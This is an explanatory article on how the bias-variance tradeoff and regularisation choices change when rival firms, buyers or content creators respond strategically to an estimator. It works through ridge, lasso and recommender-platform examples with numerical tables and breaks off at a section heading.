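# The bias-variance tradeoff when sellers, content creators and AI models respond to the estimator

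## Bias, variance and three ways others can respond to an estimate

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity, such as the price of a house or a viewer's taste for documentaries. Bias is how far its guesses are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample of data to the next. Many methods let an analyst reduce variance a lot by accepting a little bias. This is the bias-variance tradeoff, and much of applied statistics consists of finding a good balance between the two.

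Textbooks work out that tradeoff for a quantity that does not depend on anyone's estimate of it. That assumption is a poor fit for many estimators now used in markets. Rival firms run estimators of their own, video creators study what a platform recommends and make more of it, and loan applicants learn which entries on a form raise their score. Wang, Xu and Li (2025) found in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* that competition among creators should move a recommendation platform toward less bias and more variance. Other models of strategic response imply the opposite, and the ordinary theory helps explain why they differ.

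### Where the error comes from

Suppose an outcome y equals a true value f plus noise ε, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². An estimator takes in a sample of past data and returns a guess g. Another sample would have given another guess, so write m for the average of g over all the samples that might have turned up. The miss on a new outcome then splits into three pieces:

y − g = ε + (f − m) + (m − g)

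Square this and average. The cross terms drop out, because m − g averages to zero by the definition of m, f − m is a constant, and the new noise is independent of the old sample. That leaves

average of (y − g)² = (f − m)² + average of (m − g)² + σ²

or squared bias, plus variance, plus noise that no estimator can remove. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the full proof, which needs no linear model and no bell-shaped noise. It does need squared error as the measure of failure. Under that measure a unit of squared bias costs exactly as much as a unit of variance, and a forecaster working alone has no reason to prefer one to the other.

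### Ridge regression with one coefficient

Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. When the linear model is right it has no bias, but with few observations or closely related predictors its variance can be enormous. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It minimises

‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

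where X holds the predictors, one row per observation, θ is the list of coefficients, and λ is the regularisation strength. The solution has a closed form, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix. The added λI means that an answer exists even when there are more predictors than observations, a case in which least squares has no unique solution.

With a single coefficient, the formula multiplies the least-squares estimate by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared x values. The resulting estimate has squared bias λ²θ²/(S + λ)² and variance σ²S/(S + λ)².

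Suppose a platform has four ratings of documentaries from one viewer, each with x = 1, so S = 4. The viewer's true taste is θ = 1, on a scale where zero is the average viewer, and the noise in the ratings has variance σ² = 4.

| λ | Multiplier on the raw estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
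| 12 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| very large | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |

At λ = 4 the platform throws away half of what the ratings suggest about this viewer and cuts its error in half by doing so. (Predicting a fifth rating would add the noise variance of 4 to every row.)

Minimizing the total error gives λ = σ²/θ², which is 4 here, but the platform doesn't know θ. If the viewer is keener, with θ = 2, the best λ falls to 1, and λ = 4 gives a total error of 1.25, which is worse than no shrinkage. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) sets as an exercise the proof that error always falls as λ first rises from zero, so some shrinkage is better than none, though the best amount depends on θ.

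The lasso is similar to ridge but penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients instead of their squares. In the simplest one-coefficient version, it moves the raw estimate toward zero by a fixed amount λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 1, a raw estimate of 0.8 becomes exactly zero, whereas ridge would shrink it but leave it nonzero. So with many predictors, the lasso drops some of them.

### How analysts choose λ, and what they take for granted

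The formula for the best λ contains unknowns, so analysts usually choose λ using held-out data. In K-fold cross-validation, they randomly split the observations into K groups, typically five or ten. They fit the model on all groups but one, measure its squared error on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. They do this for a range of λ values and keep the one with the lowest average error.

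Cross-validation works to the extent that future observations resemble the held-out ones. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) studies ridge regression when they differ. The best penalty can then change a great deal and even become negative, which inflates the coefficients instead of shrinking them. For example, suppose the taste of the viewer above rises from 1 to 3 after the four ratings. If c is the multiplier on the raw estimate, the expected error is (3 − c)² + c². This is smallest at c = 1.5, or λ = −4/3, which cross-validation on the old ratings cannot identify.

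*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) distinguishes tuning on the original data from tuning on the shifted data, and finds that the best penalty largely behaves as usual in the second case. This helps an analyst who can get the shifted data, but much less so when the choice of λ causes the shift. If a platform tests ten values of λ on last year's ratings, it scores all ten against last year's catalogue, so the held-out errors don't reflect any differences in the videos creators would have made under each value.

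### Ridge as a posterior mean

Prior belief offers another route to λ. Suppose that before seeing any ratings the platform regards θ as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that the noise is Gaussian too. By Bayes' rule the probability of θ given the data is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xθ‖²/2σ² − ‖θ‖²/2τ²)

Multiplying the exponent by −2σ² gives ‖y − Xθ‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖θ‖², the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge estimate is therefore the most probable value of θ. Because the exponent is quadratic, the posterior is Gaussian, and a Gaussian peaks at its mean. So ridge with this λ gives the posterior mean, the average of θ given the data and the prior.

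In the viewer example, a prior variance of 1 again gives λ = 4. The prior variance replaces the unknown θ² in the earlier formula, so the platform needs to know only how much tastes vary across viewers, not this viewer's taste. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any guess, so a lone forecaster who trusts the prior can't improve on it by choosing a λ other than σ²/τ². Competition may give forecasters a reason other than accuracy to choose a different λ.

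### Very large models

In the usual textbook account, error on new data follows a U shape, falling and then rising as a model becomes more flexible. With large neural networks, error can instead peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, linear regression with no penalty and many independent predictors. When several coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, the method chooses the shortest. Let γ be the number of parameters divided by the number of observations, and set both the noise variance and the squared length of the true coefficient vector to 1. The error, excluding unavoidable noise, approaches γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1 and (1 − 1/γ) + 1/(γ − 1) when it is above 1. These formulas give 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ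 = 0.9, about 10 at γ = 1.1 and 1.5 at γ = 2.

The decomposition holds at every point on this curve, but variance doesn't always grow with model size. It becomes very large near γ = 1, where fitting involves dividing by numbers close to zero, and shrinks as γ increases further. Even so, a bigger model isn't always better. With these numbers, the error in the second descent never falls below 1, the error from guessing zero every time.

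Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and objects to the word "tradeoff", because a flexible model with a mild preference for simple answers can have both low bias and low variance. Double descent may not matter much in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that suitable regularisation removes it and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Researchers still use the split into bias and variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to the mistakes of language models, but they measure variance across repeated runs of one fixed model, not across training samples.

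### Nash equilibrium, Stackelberg leader, fixed-point rule

Once other people respond to an estimate, "the best λ" needs some vocabulary from game theory. A classroom will do as an example.

A teacher predicts each pupil's ability as w times the pupil's test score, with ability and score both measured from the class average. Ability has variance 1. Pupils want a high prediction, so they cram harder when w is larger. A pupil's score is then ability plus w·h, where h is how easily the pupil crams, which is unrelated to ability and has variance 4. The teacher's average squared error is (1 − w)² + 4w⁴.

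Suppose the teacher fits w to last year's scores, which pupils produced in response to last year's weight u. The best fit is w = 1/(1 + 4u²), so if last year's weight was 0.5, this year's is also 0.5. A rule that best fits the data people produce in response to it is called a fixed-point rule. It also gives a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. The teacher can't predict better by changing the weight while the cramming stays the same, and no pupil gains by cramming more or less at that weight. The teacher's error is 0.50.

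A Stackelberg leader commits to a rule first, knowing that others will respond to it. A teacher in that position directly minimises (1 − w)² + 4w⁴, which includes the effect of cramming, and announces a weight of about 0.42. The error falls to 0.46. This works only if the teacher keeps to the announced weight. Once pupils have crammed in response to 0.42, the best fit to their scores is a weight of about 0.59, and a teacher who usually refits will be tempted to use it.

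Research on "performative prediction", where predictions change what they predict, studies this gap in general. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the leader's rule need not be a fixed point. If the data don't respond at all, both are the ordinary supervised learning solution, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes. For data that do respond, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated refitting settles at a fixed point. It also bounds the distance from that point to the leader's rule, and the bound tightens as the data respond less.

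### Who responds, and to what

A video service can face a rival service, creators who chase its recommendations, and users who click to train their feeds. All three behave strategically around an estimator, but they pose separate problems because λ plays a different role in each, so a conclusion about one does not necessarily apply to another.

**Rivals choose their own estimators.** In *Bias-Variance Games* (Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2019), two firms predict what the same customer wants. The firm whose prediction is closer to the truth wins the customer and earns 1 minus its squared error, while the other earns nothing. Nobody manipulates the data, and the customer's wants don't change. A firm with no rival would be indifferent between a squared bias of 0.5 with a variance of 0.5 and no bias with a variance of 1. The question is whether a firm with a rival would still be indifferent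 and, if not, whether it would prefer bias or variance.

**Suppliers fit their offers to someone else's estimate.** In the model of Wang and colleagues, only the platform estimates anything. It runs a ridge regression on users' noisy ratings of existing content, and creators then reshape their content to score well against the estimated tastes. Because the ratings are collected first, the creators' response changes the catalogue but doesn't distort the data. The platform acts as a Stackelberg leader toward the creators, who reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves. It aims to maximize user welfare, which is the value users get from its recommendations according to their true tastes, not the estimated ones. The question is whether the ridge penalty λ that serves users best with a fixed catalogue is still the best when creators adapt the catalogue to the estimate.

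**People alter the data the rule uses.** The classroom is one example, and a loan applicant who tidies up an account before applying is another. Researchers call one version strategic classification, which *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) describes as the case where the data are people's best response to the rule. This can happen without a rival and without anyone changing what they offer. The more weight the rule puts on a measurement, the less reliably the measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give it, and whether refitting the rule until it stops changing is good enough.

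## Rival sellers who each choose an estimator

In the prediction contest of Feng and colleagues, each firm has its own data, and only the winner is paid, receiving 1 minus its squared error. When a firm chooses an estimator, it knows how the estimator's errors are distributed but not what its own error will be. It is therefore in effect choosing a distribution of errors, with bias b and standard deviation s (so the variance is s²).

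The main theorem assumes normally distributed errors and fixes total error, the sum of squared bias and variance, at b² + s² = 1. A firm with no rival then earns 1 − 1 = 0 on average, however it splits the total between bias and variance. A firm with a rival does best with no bias, whatever error the rival turns out to make, so neither firm has to guess what the other is doing.

### A contest for the closest prediction

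Suppose the rival misses by 0.5.

| Bias b | Spread s | Chance of winning | Expected payoff | Payoff with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38% | 0.352 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 38% | 0.345 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 34% | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 29% | 0.268 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The firm in the bottom row always misses by 1 and never wins the customer. The unbiased firm also loses most of the time, but it loses no money on its bad misses because the rival takes the customer. A firm without a rival has to serve the customer even after a bad miss, and those losses cancel its gains from good predictions. Greater spread produces more good predictions and more bad misses, so it helps a firm whose rival takes the customers it badly misjudges.

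Nearly all of the difference between the rows comes from how often the firm wins. When it wins, it earns 0.91 or 0.92 on average in each of the top four rows.

The payoff has a closed form. If the rival's error has size a, the firm expects

(s/√(2π)) × [(a + b)·exp(−(a − b)²/2s²) + (a − b)·exp(−(a + b)²/2s²)]

The formula is this short only because total error equals 1, so the terms for the probability of winning cancel. Feng and colleagues prove the theorem by differentiating the formula with respect to b and showing that the slope is never positive for any a. For example, if the rival misses by 2 instead of 0.5, the payoff is 0.216 with no bias and 0.091 with a bias of 0.8. As the rival gets even worse, all the payoffs approach zero, which is what a lone firm would earn.

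As a firm's bias grows, its payoff falls slowly at first. A firm with a bias of 0.5 loses only 2% of its payoff in the table, and Feng and colleagues describe any bias up to 0.5 as a "pretty good" strategy. So the theorem gives a firm a strong reason to avoid extreme bias but only a weak reason to eliminate a small one.

Customers benefit too. If both firms choose zero bias and their errors are independent, the customer gets the better of two predictions, with an average squared error of about 0.36, and each firm expects to earn about 0.32. If both firms choose a bias of 1, their predictions are identical, so having a second one doesn't help the customer. The customer's squared error is always 1, and neither firm earns anything.

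### When less bias or less variance hurts

The theorem is about trading bias for variance. A firm with no rival would also gain from reducing either one while holding the other fixed, but when the firm has a rival, even this can leave it worse off.

Suppose the rival's estimates are almost perfect, while the firm's have a bias of 0.5 and some spread. Occasionally the firm's estimate lands very close to the truth and the firm wins. If it then collects so much data that the spread disappears, it misses by 0.5 every time and practically never wins. Feng and colleagues conclude that getting a larger dataset can be a strategic mistake. That conclusion assumes the firm keeps its bias fixed. A firm with more data would normally regularise less, which would reduce its bias, and the extra data would then do it little harm.

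In their example of harmful bias reduction, the rival's errors are spread evenly between −1.1 and 1.1, and the firm's between −1 and 1.2. The firm can remove its bias by shifting its errors to the rival's range. This replaces errors between 1.1 and 1.2, which always lose, with errors between −1.1 and −1, which sometimes win. But winning with an error larger than 1 in size gives the firm a negative payoff, so these wins leave it worse off than losing would.

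The example only works if the error distributions cut off sharply. Feng and colleagues prove that removing bias at a given variance never hurts if the error distribution is symmetric, with a single peak and tails that flatten out, and total error is at most 1. For normal errors, they require b + s to be at most 1.

They also checked numerically how far the main theorem extends:

- With Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal ones, zero bias is still best against every rival error.
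- With logistic errors it is no longer best against every rival error, but it is best on average against anything the rival might choose.
- With uniform errors it fails even on average, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms keep some bias.
- With normal errors and a prize other than 1, zero bias is again best only on average.

Suppose the prize is larger, so that the winner earns 5 minus its squared error, and the rival misses by 1.2. A firm that always misses by 1 is certain to win and earns 4, while an unbiased firm expects about 3.5. But a firm can't know its rival's error in advance. Against an unbiased rival whose error is unknown, the firm that always misses by 1 expects only about 1.3, while the unbiased firm expects about 2.3.

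Normal errors are a reasonable assumption for ridge regression with plenty of data, because the estimate averages over many independent noise terms. The failure for uniform errors is therefore a minor concern. Fixing total error at 1 is a bigger restriction, since tuning λ is meant to reduce total error.

### Ridge regression with a rival

For the viewer in the earlier example, a lone forecaster did best with λ = 4. Suppose a firm competes for this viewer against a rival whose prediction is off by 0.5. The firm's expected payoff is 0.438 at λ = 4, peaks at 0.460 when λ is about 2.7, and falls to 0.352 at λ = 0. The firm therefore does best when it still regularises, but by about a third less than the lone forecaster.

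In 2022 Feng and colleagues added a related theorem. If the rival uses the λ that would be best for a lone firm, a firm prefers a slightly smaller one. The theorem requires five technical assumptions, which they checked numerically. Intuitively, total error is flat at its minimum, so a small cut in λ barely reduces accuracy, while the shift from bias to variance gives the firm a real advantage in the contest.

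Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on house prices, with sites such as Zillow and Redfin in mind. The data come from the 1990 California census and contain 20,640 observations on nine characteristics, such as the number of rooms and median income. They set aside 10% of the data for testing, and each of two players drew a random half of the rest. Each player then fitted ridge regressions with λ from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 10. For each pair of λ values, the players competed over every observation in the test set. The researchers repeated all of this 100 times and added up the payoffs.

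With one player, the best λ was about 100. With two players, λ = 0 was best whatever the other player did, and its advantage was largest when the other player regularised heavily.

This setting favours the theory because each player had about 9,300 observations and only nine characteristics, so least squares was already stable and dropping regularisation reduced accuracy only slightly. With more predictors than observations, λ = 0 could be disastrous, and it seems more likely that players would reduce regularisation without dropping it, as in the viewer example. Zero was also the lowest value in the range, so the test can't show whether the players would have chosen a negative penalty.

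### Two advertisers and a lasso

*Competitive Model Selection in Algorithmic Targeting* (Iyer and Ke, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a monopolist uses no penalty, but competition leads at least one firm to add one.

In this model, firms advertise to consumers who belong to one of two groups, for instance people who have visited a certain website and people who haven't. Each firm can advertise to a fixed share of all consumers and has to decide which group to favour. It earns α on average from a consumer in one group and α + β from a consumer in the other, but it knows neither number, and β is as likely to be negative as positive. A consumer who sees only one firm's advert buys from that firm, while a consumer who sees both picks a firm at random, so each firm expects half the profit from that consumer.

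Each firm has two observations, one noisy profit figure from each group. An analyst runs a lasso on them with the λ that the firm chose in advance. The estimate of β is the difference between the two figures, shrunk toward zero by λ. The firm treats the analyst's estimates as correct and advertises wherever they imply the most profit.

A monopolist only needs to know which group is more profitable, and the raw difference between the two figures is its best available evidence. Shrinking the difference never reverses its sign, so a small penalty usually doesn't affect the monopolist's decision. When it does, it's because the penalty has set the estimate to zero, which discards that evidence. Iyer and Ke prove that expected profit never rises with the penalty λ, so the monopolist chooses λ = 0, even though some shrinkage could well reduce the estimate's squared error.

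With two firms, the more profitable group may also be the more crowded one. Suppose the first group contains a quarter of all consumers, the second contains the rest, and each firm can reach a quarter of all consumers. If both firms target the first group, all their adverts overlap, compared with a third if both target the second. When the rival is equally likely to choose either group, a firm expects to keep 75% of the profit from the first and about 92% from the second.

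Suppose the firm's two figures are 3.8 for the small group and 3 for the large one. The prior beliefs in the table come from Iyer and Ke's numerical examples, where α is uniformly distributed from 2 to 4, and β and the noise in each figure are uniformly distributed from −1 to 1.

| Profit per advert after allowing for overlap | Small group | Large group | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's estimate, λ = 0 | 2.85 | 2.75 | Small |
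| Analyst's estimate, λ = 0.3 | 2.74 | 2.89 | Large |
| True expectation, given the data and the prior | 2.65 | 2.99 | Large |

The observed difference of 0.8 is partly luck, and the expected true difference is only about 0.27. A monopolist can ignore the exaggeration because both differences favour the small group. When a firm has a rival, the small group has to be better by enough to make up for the crowding, so the exaggeration would lead to a bad decision. The penalty helps the firm here by bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

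The proof follows the same logic. A tiny penalty changes the firm's decision only when the estimated advantage of the crowded group almost exactly balances the cost of crowding. Noise can make the estimated advantage very large, but the true advantage can't exceed the upper limit on β. If profits per consumer are high enough, the cost of crowding exceeds that limit, and the firm gains by switching to the less crowded group. So its expected profit rises as λ increases from zero.

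That argument works only if the rival crowds one of the groups. If the rival spreads its adverts evenly across consumers, the firm might choose λ = 0. But an unpenalised firm picks each group half the time, which crowds one of them, so its rival has a reason to use a penalty. The theorem therefore shows that at least one firm uses a penalty, but not necessarily both, although both do in a symmetric equilibrium.

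Iyer and Ke's explanation is that simpler models spread adverts more evenly, which reduces overlap and softens competition. But each firm's λ stays private, so a firm can't use it to influence its rival. The firm benefits by keeping its own adverts out of a crowded group when the evidence for going there is weak.

### What the advertising result needs

The theorem excludes two cases, one where the groups are equal in size and one where each firm can reach exactly half of all consumers. In both cases, neither group is more crowded on average. In Iyer and Ke's numerical examples, the equilibrium penalty is zero in these two cases and largest when a firm's reach matches the size of one of the groups.

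The theorem also requires enough noise. In the numerical examples, more noise leads to a higher penalty. In the model, more noise also raises the minimum profit per consumer, because Iyer and Ke assume that α is always large enough to keep its estimate positive. Higher profits make overlap more costly, and the proof relies on this as well as on the noise itself.

The result depends on the analyst. A firm that worked out the bottom row of the table for itself would make the right choice without any penalty. Iyer and Ke acknowledge that a Bayesian firm would have no use for λ, so they bring in an analyst. The firm can tell the analyst which λ to use but can't write a contract that covers everything else. They argue that real companies often work this way, because standard software minimises squared error and the information needed to calculate profit is scattered across departments. This is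 plausible for many companies, but it means that the result describes how competition changes the best correction for a somewhat naive decision process, and doesn't show that a fully rational competitor would want a biased estimate.

Two observations are also very few. Iyer and Ke mean them to represent datasets with about as many predictors as observations, where overfitting is a serious risk. A firm with thousands of observations from each group would know the difference in profit quite precisely and would probably have less reason to use a penalty.

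One extension relaxes the assumption that the data come from outside the market. The firms first compete with no data, so they advertise at random, and then learn from the resulting sales. Consumers who see both adverts choose at random, so the firms learn nothing extra from a sale about how profitable the consumer is, and the main result stays much the same.

Related work suggests that the desire to avoid overlap extends beyond the lasso. In *Algorithmic Targeting and the Precision-Recall Tradeoff*, firms rank consumers by predicted probability of purchase and decide how far down the list to advertise. Competing firms target more narrowly than a monopolist, and they advertise to fewer people when their algorithms are more correlated. If they can choose the correlation, they have an incentive to lower it.

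### Who gets the contested customer

The two results point in opposite directions mainly because of what happens to a customer whom both firms want.

| | Feng and colleagues | Iyer and Ke |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm estimates | What one customer wants | Which group earns it more profit |
| A customer whom both firms pursue | Goes to the firm with the closer prediction | Picks a firm at random |
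| Effect of a wildly wrong estimate | Costs nothing if the rival takes the customer | Can send the firm into a crowded group |
| λ without a rival | About 100 in the housing data | 0 |
| λ with a rival | 0 in the housing data | Above 0 for at least one firm |

When a contested customer goes to the firm with the closer prediction, a firm can win by being unusually accurate, and a high-variance estimator is unusually accurate more often. When the customer chooses at random, accuracy can't win the contest, so the firm can only avoid it. A noisy estimate makes the firm worse at judging when to do so.

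Changing the rules of each game confirms this. If customers in the prediction contest chose at random, each firm would earn half of what it earns alone and would again be indifferent between bias and variance. If overlapping adverts cost nothing, each advertiser would face the monopolist's problem and choose λ = 0.

So the number of competitors is a poor guide to whether λ should rise or fall. Whether customers can tell who predicted better, and act on it, matters more. Someone comparing two playlists can do this to some extent, but someone who sees adverts for two brands of shoes can't tell which brand better estimated how profitable they would be as a customer.

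*Heterogeneous Data Game* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025) varies how reliably buyers pick the better model. The buyers are data sources, such as hospitals with different patients, and each seller offers one model to all of them. There is no sampling noise, so a seller knows the right model for each hospital. The only error is the bias from using one model for different populations.

Suppose the right coefficient is 1 for 60% of the market and 0 for the other 40%. If two sellers compete and every hospital takes the model with the lower error, both sellers offer 1. The squared error is then 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. If hospitals choose noisily enough, both sellers offer 0.6, which minimises average error, and the squared error is 0.16 for the majority and 0.36 for the minority. Xu and colleagues expect a monopolist to offer 0.6 too.

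Sharp choice therefore removes bias for the largest group of buyers and increases it for everyone else. If no group makes up half the market, two sellers facing sharp choice have no stable outcome, and each keeps changing its model in response to the other. More sellers can help. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, ten sellers split between two dominant groups, with six specialising in the larger group and four in the smaller.

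### Sellers who share the same data

Variance helps a firm in the prediction contest partly because it makes the firm's errors differ from its rival's. The firms in the contest have separate data, so their errors differ by chance. Firms that train on the same data have to deliberately make their errors differ.

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, study this case for yes-or-no predictions. A user chooses a firm that is right about them and picks at random if several are. With two firms, a firm's market share is

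½ × (its accuracy + the share of users for whom it alone is right)

If users whom both firms get right split evenly between them, a user whom only one firm gets right adds twice as much to that firm's market share as a user whom both get right. Suppose two firms use the same model, which is right for 80% of users, so each has 40% of the market. One then switches to a model that is right for only 74%, including 12% whom the old model got wrong. Its share rises to 43%. The other firm is now the only one that is right for 18% of users, so its share rises too, to 49%. Together the firms now serve 92% of users instead of 80%.

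The firm that switched accepted lower accuracy and made systematic mistakes about a different set of people. This is closer to adding bias than to adding variance, although both this contest and the one with separate data reward accurate predictions. The two results are consistent if the firm aims to be right where its rival is wrong, since independent noise helps it do so when the firms have separate data and specialisation helps when they share data.

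Einav and Rosenfeld give firms a simple way to do this. A firm trains as usual but weights each example by 1/(1 + the number of rivals who get it right). They tested this on two datasets about criminal defendants and one about income, with all firms starting from the same model. With two firms using linear classifiers, the share of users for whom at least one firm predicted correctly rose by 28%, 52% and 17%. In a separate test with three firms, the largest had 36% of the market even though its model was right less than half the time. More than a quarter of all users could get a correct prediction only from that firm.

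Better data sometimes made users worse off. When two firms could use only two features, every user got a correct prediction from at least one firm. When the firms could use all the features, only 84% of users did. Weaker features made it easier for the firms to specialise in different people.

The model makes the strong assumption that users know which firm is right about them. Einav and Rosenfeld suggest that users might learn this over time through reputation or experience. If users can't tell, firms have no reason to put extra weight on exclusive customers, and so no reason to give up accuracy.

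### Buyers who combine predictions

In *Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025), firms sell models trained on separate data, and a buyer can purchase several and average their predictions. The buyer sees which methods the firms use, but not their data.

Averaging two models with the same bias leaves the bias unchanged. If their variances are also equal, it halves the variance. The second model is therefore worth half the variance to the buyer, and with two such firms in the market, each charges that amount. The bias doesn't affect the price, because the rival's model has the same bias. Each additional firm adds less than the one before, and firms enter until the next one couldn't cover its costs, so noisier models can attract more sellers.

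In the viewer example, suppose two firms each have four independent ratings and the buyer gives their estimates equal weight. If each firm multiplies its raw estimate by c, the average of the two has squared bias (1 − c)² and variance c²/2. The sum of these is smallest, at 0.33, when c = 2/3, or λ = 2. If both firms used λ = 4, the best value for one firm alone, the sum would be 0.375. Less regularisation is better simply because averaging removes some of the variance.

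Sellers can have the right incentive to make this choice. Dasaratha and colleagues show that if each extra model adds less value than the last, every firm charges the value its model adds, so an efficient set of models is always an equilibrium. Inefficient equilibria can also exist. In their setup, the buyer can only take weighted averages of the firms' predictions. A buyer who could rescale the predictions would undo the shrinkage directly, and the firms' choice of bias would matter much less.

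The answer changes if one firm chooses before the other. An incumbent may then choose more bias than would minimise its error, in order to keep a competitor out. Near the minimum, a little extra bias barely reduces accuracy. But if the competitor's model would be biased in the same direction, averaging the two can't remove the bias they share, so the competitor's model is worth less to the buyer and the competitor may decide that entering isn't worth the cost. The buyer ends up with one seller and a less accurate model than that seller could have provided. If the competitor does enter, it chooses less bias and more variance than a monopolist would. The incumbent could choose either more or less bias, because its own bias can also push the competitor toward a less biased model, which makes the combined prediction more valuable.

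## A platform that estimates tastes while creators compete

The sellers in the previous section each chose their own estimator. In Wang and colleagues' model, only the platform chooses λ, and creators respond to its estimates.

Their model builds on earlier work on competition among creators, which mostly treated users' tastes as known. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, assumed that the platform knows exactly how well each video suits each user. They left open what happens when the platform's estimates are inaccurate or biased.

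### How the platform learns tastes

The model represents each video as a vector, a list of numbers describing its content, and each user's taste as a vector of the same kind. The value a user gets from a video is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. All video vectors have length 1 and no negative entries, so the best possible video for a user has a vector that points in the same direction as the user's taste.

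The platform can work out a video's vector from the video itself, but it has to estimate tastes from ratings. Each rating is the true value of the video to the user plus random noise. For each user, the platform chooses the taste vector u that minimises

Σ (rating of video j − u·vⱼ)² + λ‖u‖²

where vⱼ is the vector of video j. This is ridge regression with videos as the observations and tastes as the coefficients. The platform uses the same λ for every user. Wang and colleagues point to similar two-stage methods in industry: YouTube has built user vectors from detailed content features, and Netflix has used video vectors for its "Because You Watched" recommendations.

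The game then runs as follows:

1. The platform chooses λ.
2. Users rate the existing videos, and the platform estimates their tastes.
3. Each creator may replace its video with any other vector of length 1, at no cost.
4. The platform ranks the videos for each user by estimated match and recommends the top K.

The platform pays creators according to how closely their content matches users' estimated tastes. Wang and colleagues allow any payment rule under which a closer match to a user never lowers a creator's pay when the other creators' matches stay the same.

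User welfare depends on users' true tastes. If the platform recommends several videos, those near the top of the list count more toward welfare because users give them more attention.

### Two definitions of the best λ

The best λ in each setting is the one that gives the highest expected welfare, averaged over the noise in the ratings. Welfare is measured with the original videos when content is fixed, and after the creators reach a Nash equilibrium when they compete. Wang and colleagues give Netflix and Amazon as examples of platforms with fixed content, and TikTok and YouTube as examples of platforms with competing creators.

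Neither definition requires the most accurate estimate of taste. A platform with fixed content needs only to rank the available videos correctly, and it can do that with a badly distorted estimate. As an example, Wang and colleagues study a platform with one user and two kinds of video, trend and niche. The two kinds have nothing in common, and there are more trend videos than niche ones.

In one of their examples, the platform has nine trend videos and one niche video. The user's taste is 0.8 for trend and 0.6 for niche, and the noise in each rating is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. As in the one-coefficient case, ridge multiplies each average rating by S/(S + λ), where S is now the number of videos of that kind.

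At λ = 1, the platform multiplies the trend average by 0.9 and the niche average by 0.5. The niche average shrinks more because it is based on fewer ratings, so raising λ tilts the estimate toward trend videos. When λ is very large, both estimates are tiny, but the ranking depends only on their ratio, which levels off at a value that strongly favors trend videos.

### Creators copy the estimate

With fixed content, the platform must choose between a trend video worth 0.8 to this user and a niche video worth 0.6. When creators compete, they can blend the two, and a video that mixes trend and niche in the same proportions as the user's taste is worth 1.

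Creators don't know the user's taste, though, and the platform rewards them for matching its estimate. The estimated match is highest for a video that points in the same direction as the estimated taste. If every creator makes that video, none can gain by switching to another, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues show that in any equilibrium at least K creators copy the estimate, provided that a closer match brings a strictly higher reward when fewer than K creators have copied it. The user's top K recommendations are then all copies of the platform's estimate.

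Welfare therefore depends on the angle between the estimated and true taste vectors. For this user, whose taste vector has length 1, the value of a recommended video is the cosine of that angle. This value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

The table applies the model's formulas to the example, with one recommended video.

| λ | Chance of recommending trend, fixed content | Welfare, fixed content | Welfare, competing creators |
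|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0.766 | 0.986 |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 0.800 | 0.961 |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 0.800 | 0.907 |
| very large | Over 99.9% | 0.800 | 0.847 |

With fixed content, the platform may recommend the wrong kind of video if the single niche rating happens to be high. At λ = 0 it makes this mistake 17% of the time. At λ = 1 the tilt toward trend almost eliminates the mistake. The tilt doesn't hurt the user, because a trend video is the right recommendation anyway.

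When creators copy the estimate, their videos have the same tilt. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cuts the random spread in the estimate's direction from about 10 degrees to about 7, but turns the average direction about 14 degrees away from the user's true taste. For small angles, the welfare loss is roughly half the average squared angle, in radians, between the estimate and the true taste. That average is squared bias plus variance, so the platform again faces the ordinary bias-variance tradeoff, this time for a direction. Here the squared bias rises by more than the variance falls, so the welfare loss increases.

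A λ of about 0.11 minimizes the squared error in the two estimated tastes. The platform's best λ is much larger than that if content is fixed, but only slightly above zero if creators compete. The two values differ in this example because bias does the platform little harm when content is fixed, while copying makes it much more harmful.

In this example, competition makes regularisation harmful, but the user is still better off with competing creators at every λ in the table, because even the most distorted blend is worth more than a pure trend video.

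### A user who prefers niche videos

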